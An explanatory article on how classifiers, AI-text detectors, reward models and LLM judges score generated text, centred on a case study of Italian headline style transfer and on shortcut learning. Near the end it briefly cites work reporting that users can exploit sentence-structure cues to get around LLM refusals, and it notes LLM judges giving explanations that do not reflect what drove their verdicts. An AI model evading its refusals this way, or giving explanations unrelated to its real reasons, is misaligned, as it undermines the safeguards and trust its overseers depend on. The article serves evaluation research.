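# Black-box classifiers as evaluators of generated text: what their scores show and how to check them

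## How classifiers are used to score generated text

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Developers build one by training a model on examples whose categories they already know, until it also categorizes new examples correctly. Researchers now also use classifiers as evaluators, to score text that another program has written. For instance, a team whose system rewrites modern sentences as Shakespearean English can run the output through a classifier trained to tell the two styles apart. The system's score is the share of sentences that the classifier labels "Shakespeare".

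Scoring generated text with classifiers first became common in text style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its meaning. It has since spread to almost every kind of writing by large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### The procedure

An evaluation of this kind starts with two or more sets of text whose labels are certain. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used 288 passages, 96 each from a single book by Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest, where it identified the right author 96.6% of the time. The test set had only about 58 passages, so this figure amounts to two mistakes.

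Three LLMs (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash) then each rewrote 96 short French texts in the style of each of the three authors, producing 864 imitations. The texts all tell the same story of a Paris bus journey. The classifier assigned 66.4% of the imitations to the author the LLM had tried to imitate, while guessing among three authors would give 33.3%. Mistral's imitations scored 76.0%, Gemini's 67.4% and GPT-4o's 55.9%. Readers would usually conclude from such numbers that Mistral is the best mimic of the three.

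Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of texts. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) used the same formula, N_right / N_total, to score generated text and called the result "transfer strength". But "right" means something different for generated text. A held-out passage has a real author, such as Proust, so the classifier can be wrong about who wrote it. An LLM wrote all of the imitations, so a "right" label means only that the classifier's output matches the author the LLM was told to imitate.

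Many evaluations also report F1, which guards against a weakness of accuracy. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, and a detector that labels every essay human. Its accuracy is 95% and it is useless. F1 combines precision, the share of texts with a given label that deserve it, and recall, the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

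The teacher's detector finds none of the machine-written essays, so its F1 for that class is zero. When there are several labels, researchers often average the F1 scores for each label to get macro-F1. The French classifier's macro-F1 was 0.965 on held-out passages.

### Style strength, content preservation and fluency

*Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017) was an early use of the procedure. Its system turned negative sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews into positive ones and vice versa, and a classifier that was 97.4% accurate on real sentences scored the results. The classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 78.4% of the system's rewrites and 83.5% of a rival system's. But the rival had changed the content of one sentence along with its sentiment, turning praise for an appetizer into a sentence about a boyfriend who disliked the beans. Human judges who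 considered the rewrites as a whole rated the two systems about equal.

According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), classifier accuracy was at first the only automatic measure in the field. Cases like the appetizer led researchers to add two more, and the usual criteria are now these:

- Style strength: does the output have the target style? A classifier measures this.
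- Content preservation: does the output still mean what the input meant? *Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes the common proxy, which is overlap with the source text. Some researchers compare the output with a human-written reference instead. The best-known overlap measure is BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which counts how many short word sequences two texts share.
- Fluency: is the output natural language? The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability.

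Any of the three scores can mislead when read alone. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) included a mock system that returned its input unchanged. On the paper's Shakespeare test, this system scored 15.35 BLEU against human-written references, while an LLM prompted with five examples scored 12.79. The style classifier labeled fewer than 1% of the copies as Shakespeare, compared with 77.1% of the LLM's sentences.

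### Four kinds of evaluator

**Style classifiers** learn from texts labeled by style, such as formal or informal, toxic or polite, or written by one author or another. Liu and Koehn trained one for each of four styles by further training BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each classifier gives a text a number between 0 and 1, and researchers take a high number to mean that the text has the style.

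**AI-text detectors** separate machine-written from human-written text. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as a function that returns 1 if an LLM generated the text and 0 if a human wrote it. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector Pangram is a trained neural network, while its competitor GPTZero relies on perplexity. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an early version of Pangram. Emi and Spero had LLMs write "mirrors" of some documents from a pool of about 28 million human ones, all from 2021 or earlier. The mirrors closely matched the originals in content, so that the detector could not rely much on subject matter.

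Researchers can use AI-text detectors to evaluate whether text they already know is machine-written reads as human. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had LLMs imitate well-known novelists. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the imitations produced by prompting alone, and 3% of those from models with extra training on the novelist's complete works. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with base models, which developers train further to make chatbots. Both continued the same human-written openings, at similar lengths. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chatbots' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. All of this text was machine-written, so authorship cannot explain the gap in either study, and Anand and colleagues treat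 the detector's output only as a sign of style.

**Reward models** learn from people's choices between two answers to the same request. The model gives each answer a single score, and is usually trained so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the first answer. If annotators keep choosing the warmer of two cover letters, warm cover letters come to score higher. Wu and colleagues describe the main use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer adjusts an LLM so that its answers score higher. People also use the score directly as a measure of quality, although it predicts the choices of a particular group of annotators.

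**LLM judges** need no task-specific training. The researcher prompts a general-purpose LLM to score a text or to choose the better of two. *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system had changed "Overall, it was horrible" to "Overall, it was great". The judge rated the difference in style 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated the preservation of content 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the prompt described 1 as "identical topic". The content score is debatable because, as the paper points out, sentiment can count as style or as part of the content, and the score depends on which of these the prompt implies.

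LLM judges can now detect AI-written text about as well as dedicated detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current LLMs whether a human or an AI had written a document, without giving them examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One team member works at Pangram, which if anything makes the prompted models' result more persuasive.

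### Why researchers use them

People can judge text instead of a classifier, but they are slow and expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues needed 28 trained writers and 516 other readers to collect 10,920 judgments on excerpts of up to 450 words. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, a team can score every version of a system during development, which no panel of readers could do. A classifier may also seem to be the only option when readers cannot recognise the property being measured, as with the house styles of Italian newspaper headlines.

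Classifiers are also more consistent than human evaluators. Human evaluations are hard to reproduce, as Ostheimer and colleagues note, because another team will recruit different people and word the questions differently. A trained classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time, and a second team can download it and check the scores. LLM judges share this advantage to a lesser degree. Ostheimer and colleagues tried 11 prompts for each criterion, found that small changes in wording could alter how well a judge performed, and averaged over the prompts to make the results more stable.

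Overlap measures such as BLEU also take little compute and give consistent scores, but they suit translation better than open-ended writing. A sentence has a limited number of good translations, while two excellent short stories written for the same request may share hardly any word sequences. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested whether measures could pick which of two candidates was closer in style to a reference text. BLEU chose correctly 86.9% of the time when the wrong candidate was a different type of writing, such as a song lyric set against an email. When both candidates were of the same type and only the author differed, the figure fell to 70.0%. In the hardest case, an LLM had answered the same request twice, once with a sample of the author's prose to imitate and once without. BLEU chose correctly 63.1% of the time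 there, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 as a judge did better in all three cases, though it too dropped to 67.8% in the last.

### What a label may rest on

An evaluation's construct is the property it is meant to measure, such as Proust's style. A cue is any feature of the text that the classifier's decision depends on. Long sentences could be a cue for Proust, and they plausibly belong to the construct. The name "Swann" could also be a cue, because all 96 Proust passages come from *Du côté de chez Swann*, but a character's name is not part of an author's style. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the construct.

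High accuracy on held-out passages does little to rule out shortcuts. These passages normally come from the same collection as the training passages, so a name or topic that gives away the author in training often does so in the test too. *Style or Content?* (2026) explains that a classifier can therefore do well on the test without learning features of style that carry over to other subject matter.

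Most of the evaluators described here are black boxes, meaning an observer can see their labels or scores but doesn't know the rule behind them. Pangram's customers, for example, send in text and get back a verdict. Liu and Koehn trained their own classifiers and have all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but their classifiers are still black boxes. BERT has more than a hundred million weights and processes a sentence in successive layers that mix information from all its words, so there is no single number to inspect for a cue such as "uses *thou*" or "writes long sentences".

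The French classifier is an exception. It gives each sequence of three to five characters a weight and adds up the weights, so anyone can list the sequences that count towards Proust, though someone still has to decide which of them reflect style.

LLM judges can explain their verdicts, but the reasons they give may not be what produced them. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated LLMs. Desai and colleagues then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt, so the dates had little effect on the verdicts.

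A classifier's score can depend heavily on something other than what it is meant to measure. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) provides an example. Its classifier identifies the author of an abstract by finding the most similar abstracts among those it already has. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers then generated new abstracts from the same outlines in a neutral style, which kept the content but removed the author's manner of writing. The classifier still picked the original author 31.0% of the time. Anyone who saw only that second figure, about sixty times the rate of guessing, could easily have concluded that the generator imitated the author's style well.

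## An example: judging newspaper style that readers cannot recognise

Most readers can tell a positive restaurant review from a negative one, so they would notice if a sentiment classifier went badly wrong. A classifier that judges the house style of newspaper headlines is harder to check. De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible to People but not to Machines*, trained programs to write headlines like those of two Italian newspapers, the left-wing *la Repubblica* and the right-wing *Il Giornale*. People who knew the papers could barely tell which one a real headline came from. A classifier did much better, so the researchers used it to judge the generated headlines. They had no reliable human judgments to compare its labels with, so they relied on a series of controls, which make the study one of the strongest cases for trusting a classifier on a task that people do badly.

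### The generators, the classifier and the matched stories

The researchers collected about 275,000 articles with their headlines from the two papers' websites. They trained one headline generator on each paper's articles. Both were pointer-generator networks, an older kind of summarizer that can copy words from an article as well as draw them from a fixed vocabulary. Each generated a headline from roughly the first 500 words of an article.

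The classifier was a separate neural network trained on real headlines to identify which newspaper each came from. It read each headline both as words and as individual characters. A generated headline counted as a success if the classifier assigned it to the newspaper the generator had learned from.

The obvious danger was that a classifier could tell the newspapers apart by topic instead of style. *Il Giornale* ran much more gossip than *la Repubblica*, so a headline about a celebrity would point to *Il Giornale* however it was written. The researchers therefore tested only on stories that both papers had covered. They took articles published at about the same time and turned each into a list of word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in that article and rare in others. They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 if two articles use the same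 words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. They used the headlines from pairs above 0.5 as the test set, about 11,000 in all. In one pair, right at the threshold, *la Repubblica* had "Egypt, government resigns surprisingly" and *Il Giornale* had "Egypt, government resigns".

There were two training sets, each with 65,000 articles from each paper:

- **train-D** left out all the matched stories, so it kept the papers' different interests.
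- **train-M** included loosely matched stories, with a similarity between 0.185 and 0.5. In one such pair, both papers covered a French presidential election. *La Repubblica* reported that the Church was backing neither candidate, and *Il Giornale* that terrorism had been defeated.

The researchers trained two generators and one classifier on each set. The table gives the classifiers' average F1 for the two newspapers. Guessing would give about 0.5.

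| Headlines | train-D | train-M |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the same mix as the training data | 0.817 | 0.810 |
| Real, from matched stories | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Generated, from the generator's own paper's articles | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Generated, from the other paper's articles | 0.615 | 0.607 |

### Real headlines

The train-D classifier's score fell from 0.817 to 0.729 when both papers covered the same events. It lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, so some of its earlier score came from topic. The train-M classifier lost only about a tenth of its advantage. It may have relied less on topic, as the researchers intended. But train-M also resembles the test set more closely, since both contain stories that the two papers covered, which could explain part of the improvement.

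Matching removes differences in which events the papers cover, but differences in angle remain because the researchers compared whole articles, not headlines. In a pair with a similarity of 0.96, *la Repubblica* asked whether the reader was an extrovert or a neurotic, while *Il Giornale* announced that profile pictures reveal our personality. A classifier could pick up the question, the vocabulary or the choice of emphasis, and people may disagree about which of these are style.

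Three annotators, each familiar with at least one of the papers, labeled 200 real headlines from matched stories. They were right 58%, 62% and 57% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On generated headlines, their accuracy was between 54% and 60%. The annotators relied only on their memory of the papers, whereas each classifier was trained on about 130,000 labeled headlines.

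### Generated headlines

When each generator worked on its own paper's articles, the classifiers scored 0.666 and 0.672. These scores alone don't show that the generators had learned a style, because they could copy words from the article that might have identified the paper.

The cross-newspaper test checks whether the classifier was mainly recognising the source of the article. The *la Repubblica* generator summarised *Il Giornale* articles, and the other way round. If the classifier had mainly been recognising the source, it would usually have named the wrong paper and scored well below 0.5. It scored 0.615 with train-D and 0.607 with train-M. So the generator's training mattered more than the article it was summarising, although the drop from about 0.67 suggests the article mattered a little.

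The less topic-biased training set barely changed these scores, raising the first by 0.006 and lowering the second by 0.008, although it had produced a gain of 0.047 on real headlines. Both the generators and the classifier changed between the two columns, so we can't tell from these scores why the gain disappeared.

As a negative control, the researchers trained another generator on an equal mix of the two newspapers. It had no single newspaper's style to learn, so the classifier should have been unable to tell its headlines apart. The average F1 was 0.47, which is about chance, because a classifier that guesses but favors one label scores slightly below 0.5. The classifier could therefore identify the newspaper only if the generator had learned from one in particular; names copied from the article, for instance, were not enough.

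### A shortcut that the generator can copy

All of these controls could succeed even if the only stylistic feature the classifier used was a punctuation mark. Suppose that *la Repubblica*'s website used curly quotation marks and *Il Giornale*'s used straight ones. A classifier that reads characters could learn to separate the papers by these marks. The *la Repubblica* generator would learn to produce curly marks because it was trained on the same headlines, and the classifier would score its output as matching the paper's style.

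Matching the stories would not help, because the researchers removed punctuation before comparing the articles. The cross-newspaper test would not help either, since the *la Repubblica* generator could put curly marks in headlines for *Il Giornale* articles too. The mixed generator would use both kinds of mark whichever paper the article came from, so the classifier's accuracy would fall to chance. Human readers would probably not notice the difference. The results would follow the same pattern as the real ones.

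The mixed generator controls well for the effect of the article, but it loses a paper's punctuation habits along with everything else specific to that paper. It therefore can't separate style from a shortcut that a generator has copied. The same problem can arise whenever a generator and its evaluator learn from the same collection of text, because the generator learns to reproduce the collection's regularities, including those the evaluator uses to tell its parts apart.

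Some of these cues might be legitimate. De Mattei and colleagues count punctuation as part of a newspaper's style, along with word choice and word order. If editors at *Il Giornale* like to build headlines around quotations, a generator that does the same reproduces a real feature of the newspaper, though this is much less than "writes like *Il Giornale*" suggests. A website's choice of character for a quotation mark is harder to defend as style. Vocabulary raises similar questions. *CHANGE-IT @ EVALITA 2020* (De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues, 2020), which describes a shared task on the same two newspapers, includes a headline from *la Repubblica* that mentions the politician Luigi Di Maio. The *Il Giornale* generator's version has "Giggino", a nickname for Luigi.

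Punctuation could have helped the classifier in the first study tell the newspapers apart. Of eight generated headlines printed in the study, seven contain a colon and seven contain quotation marks. Generators for both newspapers used these marks, so their presence alone would not identify the newspaper, but their form or position might. The study reports no score for a classifier that saw the headlines without punctuation, so the size of any effect is unknown.

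In later work on Italian headlines, a classifier could have relied largely on a single punctuation mark. *GATTINA* (Francis, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to separate journalists' headlines from LLM-written ones. It was 95% accurate on its test set and, after further training, 87% accurate on science headlines from another source, where the machine-written half came from Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. Of 3,006 headlines by that model, 2,940 contained a colon, compared with none of the 22 headlines that journalists had picked as good examples.

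Labelling every headline with a colon as machine-written would catch 98% of Phi's headlines. This rule would match the classifier's overall accuracy of 87% if about 24% of the human headlines had a colon. There is no direct evidence that the classifier used such a rule, but we can't exclude it based on accuracy alone.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports the same classifier's scores for four other LLMs, where a higher score means more like a human headline. Two of the models began about 90% of their headlines with a key phrase and a colon, and they scored 0.066 and 0.138. The other two did so 40% of the time and scored 0.201 and 0.441. Since these two used the pattern equally often but scored very differently, the colon can't fully explain the scores.

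### Adding checks on content

A style classifier that receives only the headline cannot detect whether the headline fits the article. In one example from the first study, *la Repubblica* had reported an exchange of insults between Erdogan and Netanyahu. A generator turned this into a garbled quotation in which Netanyahu calls Israel the most Zionist country and mentions a "fascist Hitler" among the Kurds. The classifier could still have assigned this headline to the right paper.

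Most headlines from this kind of generator were better than that. In *Suitable Doesn't Mean Attractive*, Cafagna, De Mattei and Bacciu (2019) asked 30 native speakers to judge them. The judges found that headlines from pointer networks suited their articles at least as well as the real ones did, but the real ones were far more inviting. So a headline can suit its article without being a good headline, and the style classifier doesn't measure either suitability or quality.

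In a follow-up later in 2020, De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues, in *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing in headline style transfer*, added two content checks. The task was now to rewrite one paper's headlines in the style of the other, and three classifiers built on BERT judged the results:

- The style classifier named the paper, with an F1 of about 0.80 on real headlines. A rewrite passed if it reversed the label that the original headline had received.
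- The headline–headline classifier checked whether the old and new headlines were about the same thing, with an F1 of 0.96.
- The headline–article classifier checked whether the new headline suited the article, with an F1 of at least 0.97.

The main result was the share of rewrites that passed all three. Real headlines reached 74.3% in one direction and 78.1% in the other, and the researchers took these figures as an upper bound.

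They compared a summarizer with a translator. The summarizer was like the one in the original study, trained on one newspaper and run on the other's articles. The translator learned from pairs of matched headlines and rewrote the headline directly. The summarizer's headlines passed the style check 61.6% of the time and all three checks 34.5% of the time. For the best translator, the figures were 84.9% and 49.6%. Average BLEU was between 0.012 and 0.023 for every system, too low to be of much use in comparing them.

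The summarizer's 61.6% is close to the 0.61 from the first study's cross-newspaper test, even though the classifier was new, so the earlier result probably didn't depend on a quirk of one network. It could still depend on a shortcut in the headlines, because BERT also takes punctuation as input and the new classifier's training data included all the headlines that the summarizers were trained on.

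The content classifiers' high scores also need careful interpretation. The researchers trained the headline–headline classifier with matched headlines as positive examples and random pairs as negative ones. Two random headlines are usually about unrelated events, so a classifier can do well by checking for a shared subject, and might miss that a rewrite had reversed who accused whom. Francis and colleagues gave their own headline–article classifier a harder test, in which it had to choose between an article's real headline and the headline of the most similar other article. It chose correctly 85.5% of the time.

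Two of the three translators were trained on the same matched headlines as the headline–headline classifier. They passed the classifier's check about 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the third translator. Training on closely matched pairs should make a translator better at preserving content, but some of the gain could come from sharing training data with the classifier.

More than ten teams expressed interest in the shared task, but none submitted a system. *IT5* (Sarti and Nissim, 2022) later used the benchmark to evaluate a family of Italian language models, and reported results from the two content classifiers but not the style classifier. All three models beat earlier systems on the headline–headline check, but only the smallest did so on the headline–article check. A system that returned every headline unchanged should also do very well on both checks, so the scores can't show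 whether the models had transferred any style.

### Which direction is harder

De Mattei and colleagues report one result that they could not explain. In most settings, they write, it was harder to turn a *la Repubblica* headline into an *Il Giornale* one than to do the reverse. Their own results seem to show the opposite. They call the two directions "rep2gio" and "gio2rep", and rep2gio has the higher overall pass rate for all four systems:

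| System | Style check, rep2gio | Style check, gio2rep | All checks, rep2gio | All checks, gio2rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 0.799 | 0.435 | 0.449 | 0.240 |
| Translator, 10,000 looser pairs | 0.815 | 0.864 | 0.436 | 0.321 |
| Translator, all 15,000 pairs | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.549 | 0.442 |
| Translator, 5,000 closest pairs | 0.845 | 0.649 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

The labels may be the source of the confusion. The paper defines rep2gio as transfer from *la Repubblica* to *Il Giornale*. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CHANGE-IT*, rep2gio instead means a summarizer trained on *la Repubblica* and run on *Il Giornale* articles, so its headlines should sound like *la Repubblica*. The first study labeled its sample headlines in the same order, with the generator's newspaper first and the article's second. If the follow-up did this too, its text and numbers agree for the summarizer. The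 labels are less clear for the translators, which have no separate generator and article.

The gap in the summarizer's pass rates may also have more to do with the classifier than with the two styles. Pass rates of 0.799 and 0.435 imply that the classifier labeled roughly two-thirds of the generated headlines as *la Repubblica*. The first study's classifiers seem to have leaned the same way. With train-D, the F1 on cross-newspaper headlines was 0.682 for *la Repubblica* and 0.548 for *Il Giornale*, a pattern that appears when a classifier assigns too many headlines to *la Repubblica*. If the BERT classifier also labeled unclear headlines as *la Repubblica* by default, that would make *Il Giornale*'s style look harder to imitate. One test would be to run the BERT classifier on headlines from a generator trained on both papers and count how often it assigns each label.

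## What an accuracy figure shows and what it leaves open

If a classifier can tell two newspapers' headlines apart better than chance, the headlines must differ in some way, and the accuracy sets a minimum on the size of the difference. But the accuracy doesn't show what the difference is, and it guarantees nothing about headlines from other sources, including a text generator.

### The minimum difference

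Imagine that each newspaper draws its headlines from a lottery over every possible headline. One paper draws headline x with probability P(x) and the other with probability Q(x). The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the gaps between these probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is 0 if every headline is equally likely in both papers, and 1 if no headline could appear in both.

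Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the limit that TV places on every classifier. Schnell's subject is AI-text detectors, but the argument works for any two sources. Suppose that half the headlines come from each paper. The best possible classifier names whichever paper is more likely to print a given headline, so it is wrong only when the headline came from the less likely one. Its error rate is ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)). The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each paper's probabilities add up to 1, so this simplifies to:

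lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2

A classifier can therefore be right at most (1 + TV) / 2 of the time, so if its accuracy is a, TV is at least 2a − 1. For example, an accuracy of 80% means that TV is at least 0.60.

Accuracy on a small test set is only an estimate. If a classifier gets 80% of 200 headlines right, its true accuracy could plausibly be 75%, which would lower the minimum TV to 0.50. The formula also assumes equal numbers of texts from each source. Without that balance, it would wrongly imply that the teacher's detector, which reached 95% accuracy by labeling every essay human, had found a difference. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) avoids this problem with a version in which TV is at least the accuracy on one class plus the accuracy on the other, minus 1. For the teacher's detector, that minimum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

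Poor accuracy doesn't show that two sets of text are similar, because the classifier may just be weak. In the Italian headline study, three people were right 57% to 62% of the time on matched stories, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.14 to 0.24. The better classifier's F1 of 0.776 on such headlines from the same newspapers implies a TV of at least about 0.55.

Even a good classifier can be no more accurate than chance if its cutoff is in the wrong place. Suppose a detector gives every human text a score of 0.1 and every AI text 0.3, and labels a text as AI if it scores above 0.5. On an equal mix of the two, it will label everything human and be right half the time, although a cutoff of 0.2 would make it perfect.

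Texts can differ in ways that no practical classifier can detect. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, describes schemes that hide a signal in a model's output so well that no efficient program can find it without a secret key. The marked and unmarked outputs must still differ statistically, and someone with the key can tell them apart.

### Equally accurate classifiers with different scores

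Suppose that two features, A and B, each occur in 80% of the *Post*'s headlines and 20% of the *Times*'s, and that they occur independently of each other within each paper. A might be a curly quotation mark and B an ironic tone.

One classifier uses only feature A and labels a headline "*Post*" whenever A is present. It is right for 80% of the *Post*'s headlines and 80% of the *Times*'s. Another classifier does the same with feature B and is also 80% accurate.

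Now a researcher builds a generator meant to write like the *Post*. It has learned to use A as often as the *Post* does, in 80% of headlines, but not when to use B, which appears in half of its headlines. The table includes a third classifier, which uses both features and guesses when they point to different papers.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy on real headlines | Generated headlines labeled *Post* |
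|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 80% |
| B only | 80% | 50% |
| A and B | 80% | 65% |

The researcher would report a success, a failure or something in between, depending on which classifier was available. If the researcher means irony by "style", the generator has learned nothing about style, and only the B classifier's score reflects that.

If A and B are the only differences between the newspapers, no classifier can be more accurate than the A and B classifiers, so a better classifier can't settle the matter. Both features appear together in 64% of the *Post*'s headlines and 4% of the *Times*'s, and neither appears in 4% and 64%, respectively. Headlines with only A make up 16% of each newspaper's headlines, as do headlines with only B, so having just one feature doesn't indicate which newspaper a headline came from. TV is therefore exactly 0.60, and the highest possible accuracy is 80%.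 Comparing the classifiers' labels on individual headlines would be more useful than comparing their accuracies, because the A and B classifiers disagree on 32% of real headlines.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a similar case by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A classifier could therefore use shape, size or position, and any of the three would work on new pictures made in the same way. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the stars and moons in other places.

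### How researchers found the problem in text

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the large datasets for this task, researchers showed premises to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

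Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, although it should be impossible to choose the right label without the premise. The classifier was right for 67% of one dataset, SNLI, and about 53% of another, MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. They often added "not" or "nobody" to contradict a premise, and often added a purpose when writing something that might be true, as in the instructions' example of puppies running "to catch a stick".

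The researchers then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied partly on the clues. But it had also learned more than the clues, because 72.7% is about twice the accuracy of guessing, on examples where the clues tend to suggest the wrong answer.

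Models trained on the same data can have similar test accuracy and still go wrong in different ways. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then gave them pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words but don't imply each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better versions used syntax, while the others treated a sentence as something like an unordered bag of words.

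D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 100 models to rate how similar two sentences are. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. But some models rated "a woman is walking" as much closer to "a nurse is walking" than to "a mechanic is walking", and others much less so. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of where in that range it would fall.

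D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy, so that the most accurate model has to use it. Training an evaluator several times with different random seeds can expose a cue that only some versions use, but it can miss a cue that they all use. If one newspaper's website always used curly quotation marks, every version would probably learn them, and the versions would agree on generated headlines too.

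Later work has found similar shortcuts in newer data and models. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had LLMs write hypotheses using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. BERT-based classifiers then correctly identified 86% to 96% of the labels from the hypothesis alone. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current LLMs rely on associations between sentence structure and subject area, which users can exploit to get around a model's refusals.

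Proebsting and Poliak trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the human workers' sentences. It was right for 72% of new human sentences and 88% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's sentences seem to contain some of the same giveaways more consistently than people's do. Generated text can therefore score higher than human text if it contains more of the giveaways the classifier relies on.

A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a particular classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found ten surface patterns in MultiNLI that were associated with a label. They had an LLM remove each pattern from examples while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier became less confident in the associated label. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design, relied on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every"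 in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten.

They also trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found 20 patterns, 13 of which were common enough to test, and removing those 13 made no significant difference. The edited reviews kept their sentiment, so the classifier could still have relied on other positive or negative words, but those words are part of the sentiment it is meant to detect. The result comes from a single training run on each of two datasets. It is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that any strong association between a word and a label is a shortcut.

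### Generated text is a new source

D'Amour and colleagues describe held-out accuracy as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the same source as its training data. A generator is a different source, and it may produce headlines that neither newspaper would print. The classifier's labels for those headlines don't affect its measured accuracy. If all the generated headlines were of this kind, a classifier with 80% accuracy could label anywhere from none to all of them as the *Post*'s.

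A score on generated text can still give a lower bound on TV, because TV is also the largest gap between two sources' chances of producing any given kind of text. Headlines that the B classifier labels as the *Post*'s are one such kind. They make up 80% of the *Post*'s real headlines and 50% of the generated ones, so the TV between the generator and the *Post* is at least 0.30. The A classifier labels 80% of both sets as the *Post*'s, so its scores can't distinguish this generator, which fails to reproduce the irony, from a perfect imitation of the *Post*.

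An evaluation should therefore report the classifier's score on real text from the target source next to its score on generated text. A large gap in either direction shows that the two differ, but equal scores don't show that they are alike. If the generated text scores much lower, the generator has missed something the classifier can detect. If it scores much higher, the generator may be exaggerating a cue, as GPT-4 seems to have done.

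Equally accurate evaluators can disagree about generated text, as a study of reward models shows. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons between summaries, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Each model then chose the best of 16 new summaries. Two models that had been pretrained separately on general text chose different summaries more than half the time.

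Some of these disagreements may have been about summaries of nearly equal quality. But models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen summaries significantly lower scores than the model that had selected them. Models from the same pretraining run gave them higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the selecting model's quirks.

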